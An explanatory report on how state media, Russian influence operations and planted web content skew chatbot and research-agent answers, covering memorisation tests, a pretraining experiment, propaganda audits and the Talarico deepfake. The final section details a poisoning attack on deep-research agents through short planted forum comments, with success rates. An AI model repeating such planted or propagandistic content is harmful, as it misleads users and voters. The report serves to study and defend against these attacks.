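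Memorisation explains the models' completions of official phrases better than guessing does, even though official slogans are repetitive. The researchers counted the different endings that each opening had in a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese web documents. Of the ordinary openings, 44% had only one ending, compared with 6% of the official ones, so the official phrases were harder to guess. The test cannot show whether a model learned a phrase from a newspaper or from a blog that quoted it, and a completion rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the training data was official text.

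### Adding the articles to a model

To find out whether such text changes answers, the team added it to Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They continued the pretraining of separate copies on different Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with a similar mix of broad topics, years and lengths
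- general web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media

Every copy then went through the same fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

The web pages and unscripted articles matter more than the headline result because they test whether any Chinese text, or any coverage of Chinese politics, would make the model as friendly to Beijing as the scripted news does. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received only the fine-tuning. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers took no measurements before that point, so fewer articles may be enough.

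This figure counts how often the answers moved towards the government, not how far. A model that added one kind adjective to every answer could score close to 100%. Some of the changes were much larger than that, as the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show:

| Extra training text (64,000 examples) | Gist of the answer in Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government |
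| General web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

The effect was strongest in Chinese, carried over to Japanese and to a lesser extent Korean, and also reached English.

Conditions in the experiment favoured a large effect. The model's training data contained little other Chinese text to offset the articles, and the articles came last, when training tends to have the strongest effect. When the team translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, the effect shrank. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can tilt a model's answers, but it provides little evidence of how large the tilt would be in a commercial model, whose developer mixes such articles with trillions of other words.

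### The same question in Chinese and English

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT without state media to see what changes, so the researchers compared answers in different languages instead. Because the added articles had affected Chinese answers most, a commercial model trained on similar text should give answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was which. The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other subjects. With an AI model as judge, the figures for China were 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude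 3 Opus, so the gap was wider for each company's larger model. All four models are American, but regulators had spent the previous year warning about censorship in Chinese models such as DeepSeek, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

Test questions such as whether a leader is a dictator may not resemble what people really ask. The team therefore repeated the audit with 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, users asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work, so a slanted answer could reach people who never used the chatbot. The researchers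 did not test whether the answers changed readers' minds.

### Thirty-seven other countries

China might be a special case, so the last study covers countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Vietnamese meets this threshold, but Spanish does not, and the press of many countries contributes to what a model learns from Spanish text. The team used 4,941 prompts to ask four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, according to the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the national-language answer was slightly more critical.

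This is a correlation, and only six of the 37 countries fall into the index's worst category. But the researchers ruled out some obvious alternative explanations. Asking about the United States and China in the same 37 languages generally did not reproduce the pattern, so these languages do not just produce more flattering answers about every country. Comparing against Spanish instead of English made little difference, so the result does not depend on English text being unusually critical of unfree countries. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders than about institutions, especially in the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

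The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English audit and the country comparison with models current when the paper came out, and the main patterns held. The newer models completed many more of the official phrases, but according to the site's page *Memorization Evidence*, the team prompted them differently and allowed longer answers, so the old and new rates are not strictly comparable. Unlike the original, the repeated audit left out questions that a model refused to answer.

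### How much of the gap comes from state media?

A generally warmer tone in Chinese cannot explain the results, because it would also have shown up in questions about other subjects. A more serious possibility is that people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English, even without instructions from the state. In the Llama experiment, general web pages made answers more favourable, but scripted news had a larger effect. The audits of commercial models cannot separate these two effects. Censorship makes them even harder to separate, because when a government deletes criticism by ordinary writers, the text that remains looks like popular support.

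The same doubt applies outside China. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found that answers leaned more towards Russia in the languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably and the government gave Ukraine less support at the United Nations. Either propaganda or people writing their sincere opinions could produce that pattern.

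Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace national bias to fine-tuning. They tested seven open models before and after fine-tuning, asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Before fine-tuning, six of the seven were close to neutral on China. After fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Asking in Chinese instead of English had no statistically clear effect across the seven models.

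This finding limits Waight and colleagues' claim but does not refute it. Bladon and Bent used incidents in which any country could play either role and left out subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, whereas the official text in CulturaX clusters around China's leaders and institutions. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their multiple-choice test may miss bias that a model has before fine-tuning. In the Llama experiment, every copy received the same fine-tuning, so the differences between them must have come from the added documents. Pretraining and fine-tuning probably both matter, and a claim that a developer imposed bias on its own model needs separate evidence.

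A comparison across developers gives some support to a shared cause. In *Clash of Languages* by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in political neutrality as the choice of model did, and the eleven models shifted in similar ways. The shifts should differ more if each company's fine-tuning were responsible. Training on similar web text and quirks of translation are both plausible causes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds sizeable shifts between languages on a political scale and treats them mainly as a measurement problem.

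### An unintended effect that a state could exploit

Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Chinese officials wrote for newspaper readers, and the effect on chatbots was a by-product. This report defines data poisoning as deliberate, so this influence doesn't qualify. But the office manager who asks about a foreign supplier's links to its government could still get an answer that favours that government.

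The researchers expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is little used elsewhere and scarce in training data. Their small study of vaccination schedules suggests that the effect isn't limited to propaganda. They asked three models in 56 languages when children should receive particular doses, and looked at countries whose official timing differs from the American one. They estimate that GPT-4o would give the national timing about 8% of the time for a country that is home to 60% of its language's speakers, and almost 17% of the time for one that is home to 98%. Health ministries had apparently influenced the answers just by publishing in their own language, though the models still gave the American timing far more often.

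Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured where training data are thin enough for this to matter. They counted the pages in two large open datasets that came from state media, ranging from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% in CulturaX partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies on other sites.

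State media made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of English-language pages. Government-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These shares are based on 2025 labels for every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The last jump happened mostly because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages, which increased the controlled outlets' share without their having to publish more.

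A government that wanted to influence AI answers this way could keep its news free to read, order its newspapers to repeat exact phrases, and publish more in languages with little other text. Its intent would be very hard to prove because it would be using real newspapers with real readers, unlike operations such as Russia's Pravda network, which publishes in bulk on purpose-built sites. The effect would be slow and diffuse, better suited to shaping a country's image than to influencing a single purchase.

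### Disclosure, filtering and a second language

Waight and colleagues had to test for memorised phrases because developers keep their training data secret. OpenAI says it uses Common Crawl, but a buyer cannot tell from this how much of the Turkmen or Chinese text came from a government. A more useful disclosure would give that share for each language. Li and colleagues have released their articles, labelled by outlet and degree of state control, so developers could calculate the share for news sites with little effort. Disclosure would also have to cover fine-tuning, or it would leave out the changes that Bladon and Bent measured.

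State media is hard to filter out of training data. A developer who blocked every known Chinese government and news site would remove at most about 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX and leave the copied passages on other sites. Searching for the wording would catch more, but it requires a large collection of official text to compare against. It would also remove up to a quarter of the documents that mention certain leaders or institutions, including pages that quote an official statement to criticise it. In Uyghur, dropping all government-controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the available pages (58.5% of 17.8%). Filtering also can't restore what censors deleted. Adding independent reporting, if necessary by paying publishers who now block collection, would address the imbalance more directly.

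Training data free of state media would not protect a chatbot that then retrieves state-media articles. Li and colleagues gave four older models such articles to consult on 251 disputed territories. In half of the 16 combinations they tried, the answers agreed with Wikipedia less often than when the models had no articles. Using articles from the media of all the rival claimants made answers more consistent between languages, but those answers agreed with Wikipedia least often.

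Users can ask the same question in two or three languages, which is easy with machine translation. If the answers conflict, users have reason to check a primary source, but they can't assume the English answer is right, since English text has slants of its own. How often answers conflict depends on the model and the subject. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the same votes to eight models in Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 answered consistently across languages on 97.9% of the votes, while a model from the French company Mistral did so on only 50%.

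Agreement between languages is weaker evidence, because a model can have the same slant in all of them. In the repeated Chinese-English audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap. According to the companion site's *Model Audit* page, this was because the model's English answers about China were already strongly favourable. In a direct comparison, it was the most pro-China model in both languages. A developer could also close the gap by translating every question into English without the user seeing it. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the symptom without removing the influence.

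## Russian influence operations and chatbots: the Pravda network and the Texas Senate video

The people behind Russia's Pravda network probably intend to influence chatbots, unlike the Chinese officials who script newspaper articles. The network is an influence operation, an organised and usually covert attempt to shape what a public believes. In 2025 its roughly 150 sites published tens of thousands of articles a week, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* (2026) gives a later count of nearly 300 sites, all posing as legitimate news outlets.

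### Evidence that the network targets machines

LLM grooming means publishing content in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it and repeat it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, the digital forensics group of the US think tank Atlantic Council, concludes that the Pravda network almost certainly exists to do this. The evidence is circumstantial. No human audience could read that many articles, so the volume makes more sense if the articles are meant for software. The English-language site also provides a list of its pages to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and archives, which makes the whole site quick to copy.

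Ordinary news publishers also provide such lists because they want to appear in search results, and propagandists had reasons to flood search engines long before chatbots existed. According to Lawfare, the network targets both search engines and chatbots. The same pages can reach both now that chatbots search the web. An internal order or budget could show whether the network intended to target chatbots, but DFRLab does not cite one.

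### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, published the best-known test of the network's influence in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated them. One question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots said he had, according to the Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website.

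About seven weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and got a very different result. They put each of 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network.

The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five about obscure details found only in Pravda stories, and added three about famous falsehoods that major media had already debunked. None of the 96 answers about the famous falsehoods cited the network. But the mix can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had been among the 160 responses to the NewsGuard questions, the rate would have been only 13%.

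Chatbots' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In an earlier audit in June 2024, NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as though it were true, and as a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has a safety problem, but nobody has deceived it or its user. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) found Russian state-attributed content in almost a quarter of answers to malicious questions and in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones.

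The two teams also counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also say that NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or coding rules, so outsiders cannot check its count. NewsGuard also tested smaller services, such as Pi and You.com, which may have had weaker safeguards. Some companies may have fixed their chatbots in the weeks after NewsGuard's widely cited report.

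The 5% figure is also sensitive to the choice of questions. Each question accounts for 32 answers, so the rate would have more than doubled if the chatbots had repeated a false claim in every answer to one more question. Neither audit shows how often an ordinary user sees Russian propaganda, because the researchers deliberately asked about false claims.

### Audits from 2026

The results of later audits differ just as much. The British think tank Demos tested 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and that the EU and the US have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien reported the results for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested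 chatbots with false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects that pro-Kremlin sites cover and mainstream media do not.

| Audit | Questions about | Systems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated a false claim |
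| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Famous falsehoods and obscure details | 4 chatbots | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 5 models | 16.6% endorsed the material or treated it as legitimate; another 30.9% left out that the source was under sanctions |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories, each asked about in two ways | 6 chatbots | About 75% debunked the story |
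| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects without mainstream coverage | 2 models | 70% and 71% repeated a false or contested claim |

GDI's failure rates depend heavily on whether failure means repeating a claim or presenting it as true. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers but presented it as true in only about 20% (28% of the answers that repeated it). Mistral Large presented it as true in 34% of its answers. The repetition rates include answers that quote the Russian defence ministry and warn that nobody else has confirmed the report. Answers to the same question also vary by chance. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes.

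NPR's test is the most useful for someone deciding where to look things up, because it included ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, even though a search page passed if just one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, whether or not a reader would have clicked it. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context.

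The Demos results are weaker evidence about the chatbots most people use. OpenAI replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only to developers and that the company had since retired it. Mistral also distinguished the raw model tested from its finished product. Still, a company that builds its own assistant may start from a cheap model like these, without the protections of a consumer chatbot.

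Another benchmark tested what models had learned in training, without web search. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* (2026) reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions to 60 models in three languages. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) ranks Opus 4.7 first. But GDI found that a Claude model with web search often repeated Russian claims. The tests used different models and questions, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a well-trained model can still be vulnerable to what it retrieves.

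### Grooming or a data void?

A data void is a subject with little reliable information, so poor sources dominate search results. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They reason that if the network had groomed the chatbots, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, including 20 in answers about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

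This pattern fits a data void but doesn't rule out grooming, because a data void helps grooming succeed. A competent propagandist would aim at subjects that nobody else covers, and can create one by inventing an event. Lawfare gives the example of a Danish F-16 pilot who never existed. Honest newspapers had no reason to write about him, so the false story had no competition at first.

However, 17 of the study's 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link to support the claim, which is harder to reconcile with successful grooming by Pravda's own pages. Gemini gave the most false answers, while almost all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. The false answers could have come from training data, other websites or guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues think guesswork is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots gave the same false answers. Counting visible citations may also miss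 some influence, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without showing any citations.

Better experiments could separate these causes. Researchers could:

- ask the same questions with the network's pages available and blocked
- ask before and after the network starts publishing on a subject
- compare a false story on one site with a similar story on a hundred
- turn web search off, and compare models trained before and after the pages entered public archives

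If a hundred copies of a false claim misled chatbots no more often than one copy, the main cause would be the data void, meaning the lack of other sources on the topic, and the bulk publishing would be largely wasted. If a chatbot still gave the false answer with web search turned off, that would suggest the answer came from its training.

GDI ran a small version of the first experiment on Claude. Before GDI blocked 191 sites, they appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers. Afterward, they appeared for only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but other pages may have carried the same claims. NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

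### Forty thousand pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab examined whether Pravda articles could also reach chatbots' answers by a slower route, through training data. The Common Crawl archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release has roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Their share of the material on a subject that few others write about could be much larger.

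DFRLab supports its warning by citing Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but they did not test whether documents can plant false beliefs. A model also may not have learned a text that is in the archive, because developers filter what they download. DFRLab therefore ran a memorisation test like that of Waight and colleagues. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the first sentence of a known article.

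This test could not show whether Llama had learned from the Pravda network, because the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab could only test older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by Russia's RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

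Technical accidents can also determine what enters a model's training data. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, spread state media under other names. Most of its pages load their text with JavaScript, which runs in a visitor's browser. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so it saved those pages empty. Press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's Iraq War documentary.

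The test used the model before any fine-tuning for conversation, and DFRLab did not check whether the finished chatbot would call the laboratory story false. The model's ability to recite the article therefore does not show that the chatbot would endorse it. A model can debunk a falsehood without searching the web only if it has already learned about it. DFRLab also says that only a full retraining can remove such material, which goes further than the evidence. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, additional training weakened the behaviour they had planted, though nobody has shown that this works for propaganda.

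### The false video about James Talarico

The Texas case involved two videos on X in October 2026 and did not depend on bulk publishing or training data. In the videos, a man calling himself Zyon Lewis falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting him. Talarico taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and Zyon Lewis is the name of a real former pupil. The real Lewis told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him. A detection tool rated both videos more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

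The main events are listed below in Texas time. The time of the post comes from its ID number, which encodes when it went up on X. The other exact times come from the web copies that Lead Stories saved.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October | Early voting opens |
| 20 October, about 10:10 a.m. | The account posts the videos |
| 21 October, morning | Three AI tools repeat the accusation |
| 21 October, 11:54 a.m. | Lead Stories saves a copy of the post |
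| 21 October, about 1:00 p.m. | Lead Stories searches Google News and Yahoo News and finds no matching report from an established outlet |
| 21 October, by 1:45 p.m. | NewsGuard's debunking is online |

The operators had prepared. According to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, the account was created in September, and 15 automated accounts shared the post at once. The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours.

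On 21 October, Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, attributed the videos with high confidence to a Russian operation called Storm-1516. Clemson University and ISD also attributed them to Storm-1516, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against the Democratic politician Tim Walz in 2024. Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, said that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit congressional candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). But *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) found that, as of the evening before the election, there was no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the US cybersecurity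 agency CISA.

Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) describes the test. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the claim. An account on X had just accused him, so a bare "yes" would have been literally true, but it would have left out the important information that nobody had confirmed the accusation or even who was making it.

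Developers don't normally retrain a model within a day, so the claim almost certainly reached the tools through search or another live source. The news searches at about 1 p.m., almost 27 hours after the post, are unusually direct evidence of a data void.

It is unclear whether Storm-1516 wanted to reach chatbots. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks it may have benefited from them without intending to. A video of a man speaking to the camera is an obvious way to persuade people, and an operation aimed mainly at machines would probably have published a lot of text as well.

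The effect on voters is unknown. The view count may include bots, repeat views and people outside Texas, and it doesn't measure chatbot use. There are no public figures for how many people asked the three tools about Talarico, how often each tool repeated the claim, or when it stopped. The false content appeared in the chatbots' answers, but there is no evidence either way on whether those answers changed any votes. The election result can't show whether they did, because so much else affects a Senate race.

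### Wrong election answers without an attacker

Chatbots also gave voters false answers that nobody had planted. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the web version.

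Such errors could do more damage than the Talarico video. A smear works only if voters believe it and care enough to change their decision, whereas a wrong deadline can stop a committed supporter from voting. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. These errors are easier to fix, though, because election offices publish the correct rules, and a chatbot can fetch them or send the voter to the official page. There was no comparable page about the Talarico video on the morning of 21 October.

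### Other state campaigns

Russia is using more than one method, and other countries are also interested in chatbots. In August 2026, OpenAI disrupted a Russian campaign that used a fake think tank, and Israel has reportedly funded content written for chatbots. Like Prigozhin's fake human rights organisation, a fake institute may appeal to propagandists because it looks like an expert source that a model can cite. Demos warns that governments could adopt generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. But a contract or a fake website shows only that someone tried to influence chatbots' answers.

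### Blocking, warnings and faster reporting

Blocking known propaganda sites is the simplest defence. A developer can exclude them from a chatbot's search results immediately and from the training data of the next model. This should work better against Pravda's own pages than against Chinese official text, most of which appeared on other people's sites. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl before training on them, especially for smaller developers, who are more likely to rely on public data and less likely to filter it thoroughly.

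GDI's experiment shows a limitation of blocking, because removing the sites did not noticeably reduce agreement with their claims. NewsGuard reports much better results in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*. When it added two sets of its own data to commercial models as a filter, false claims disappeared from their answers. Ten leading chatbots had given disinformation in one of every five answers to the same questions. However, NewsGuard sells such data, and the test covered false claims already linked to Russian operations, so it provides little evidence of how the filter would handle a claim that is a few hours old. In the Talarico case, a list of propaganda sites would not have helped against a new account on X.

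Blocking can also leave a chatbot without the evidence it needs to explain where a false story came from. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, 30 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda did not use it to support the claim, but only one of those 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". A chatbot that cites such a site should say what the site is.

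Warnings about thin sourcing are more promising for new claims, because nobody has to prove the claim false first. A chatbot can check how recently a story appeared, how many independent outlets reported it, and whether they all rely on the same source. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude said every report it found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. In GDI's test, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral.

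The warning also has to come early. When NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't say the story was doubtful until the sixth paragraph. For a serious accusation against a named person, the lack of confirmation belongs in the first sentence. Some true accusations will get the same warning, because real victims may also speak before any reporter has checked their story. That is reasonable, since "no news organisation has confirmed this" is accurate whether the unconfirmed accusation is true or false.

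Faster reporting gives chatbots reliable sources on topics that lacked them, and a single article may be enough. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found him debunkings that existed only in Turkish. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks in a model's training data may also greatly improve its later answers.

But checking takes time, and someone still had to phone the real Zyon Lewis. Propagandists can lengthen the delay. Alyukov and colleagues point to Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk claims. Answering every request would waste time and publicize obscure falsehoods, so fact-checkers have to choose the claims that are already spreading. Newsrooms and election offices can still shorten the delay by agreeing before a vote whom to call and where to publish a correction.

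## Misleading research assistants with one forum comment: the Cornell Tech experiment

The Russian operation behind the Talarico videos needed a prepared account, two AI-generated videos and a group of bots. Getting an AI system to recommend a fake product may take much less. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested how deep-research agents respond when someone adds a sentence or a paragraph to an existing web page, such as a forum thread. These agents are AI systems that run many searches to answer one question and then write a report with citations. The team published the study in May 2026 and later revised it.

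### Many searches, the same few pages

Suppose the office manager asks a deep-research agent which antivirus software to buy. The agent splits this into smaller questions, such as which products do well in tests, what they cost and what users complain about. It sends each one to a search engine, reads the results and uses them to plan more searches. Then it arranges its notes in an outline and writes the report.

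The researchers studied three open-source agents. STORM looks at a question from three perspectives over three rounds and retrieved about 28 pages per question. Co-STORM has several AI agents discuss the subject and retrieved between 12 and 13 pages. OmniThink builds a branching map of the topic and retrieved about six. All three used Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

The agents' searches overlap a lot because they all concern one subject and go to the same search engine, which tends to rank detailed, first-hand discussions highly. Running more searches therefore reduces the influence of any single page less than one would expect. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content, such as forum threads and wikis, which ordinary users can add to or edit. More than half of these pages were on Reddit.

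To measure the overlap, the team used 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency and restaurants near Austin. Most were rewordings of a few basic questions. The paper's recurrence score is the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieves a given page:

recurrence = questions that lead to the page ÷ all questions on the topic

STORM retrieved the same page for 16 of the 33 questions about Xfinity, an American internet provider, which gives a score of 0.48. Almost every topic had at least one editable page that came up for two or more questions. STORM found 48 such pages for Xfinity and six for antivirus software, but only one for weight-loss supplements, where health authorities' sites may have displaced forums in the search results. Anyone can look for such pages with ordinary searches, so an attacker does not need to know exactly what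 a user will ask.

### Exposure and mention

The researchers invented a product or service for each topic and counted how often the agents' reports named it. An agent first has to retrieve the altered page, which the paper calls exposure, and then has to include the name in its report. No report named an invented product without exposure, so:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

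If an agent retrieves a page for 48% of questions and names the product in half of those cases, 24% of its reports on the topic will contain the name. The attack's success also depends on the probability that a reader acts on the report, which the experiment did not measure.

The researchers considered it unethical to post the text on the real web, so they instead built a simulator that sat between each agent and its search results and added text whenever a chosen page appeared. In the main experiment, they added about 13 words to the snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a link. They altered either one page or up to three.

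| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | up to 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | up to 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | up to 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

The paper's introduction highlights a finding that one altered page produced mentions 38–51% of the time, counting only runs in which the research assistant was exposed to that page. Among all runs for which the researchers had a target page, the share was 22–37%. Because runs without a target page were excluded, this second figure is not an estimate for everything people might ask.

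The researchers conclude that an attacker's main obstacle is exposure, not persuasion. This holds for citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, but not for mentions. In every row of the table, the agent was more likely to retrieve the page than to name the product afterwards. When the team altered every matching page in a Reddit community, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4% but its mentions fell to 20.0%. OmniThink cuts what it reads into short pieces and passes on only the three most relevant to each section of the report, so much of the planted text probably never reached the final stage.

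Some fake products and services were also easier to promote than others. Among reports whose agent had retrieved the altered page, a fake roadside assistance company appeared in 45–100%, depending on the agent, and a fake cryptocurrency in 0–30%. The fake antivirus product appeared in 60% of such reports from STORM, 50% from Co-STORM and 20% from OmniThink. With only 11 antivirus questions, a single report could change these rates noticeably, but they suggest that the office manager has reason to be careful.

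### Thirteen words in a snippet, 130 on a page

The 13 words made up about a third of what the agent saw of the altered page, because an ordinary snippet is only about 25 words long. The small word count is less alarming than it sounds, because the attack also depends on Google picking that one comment for the snippet, which a real commenter cannot control.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers gave the agents complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with a planted paragraph of about 130 words at the end. The planted paragraph made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of all the text the agents retrieved. When exposed to it, Co-STORM still named the fake product in 52.5% of its reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%.

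The paper compares these rates with those for one altered snippet and finds only modest declines. But the full-page experiment altered up to three pages, so three altered snippets are a fairer comparison. On that comparison, the rate of mentions given exposure fell by 9 to 12 percentage points for each agent. As a share of all runs, mentions fell from 41% to 19% for Co-STORM, from 46% to 31% for STORM and from 33% to 18% for OmniThink. Longer pages therefore weaken the attack considerably, though a mention in one report in five would still be useful to an advertiser.

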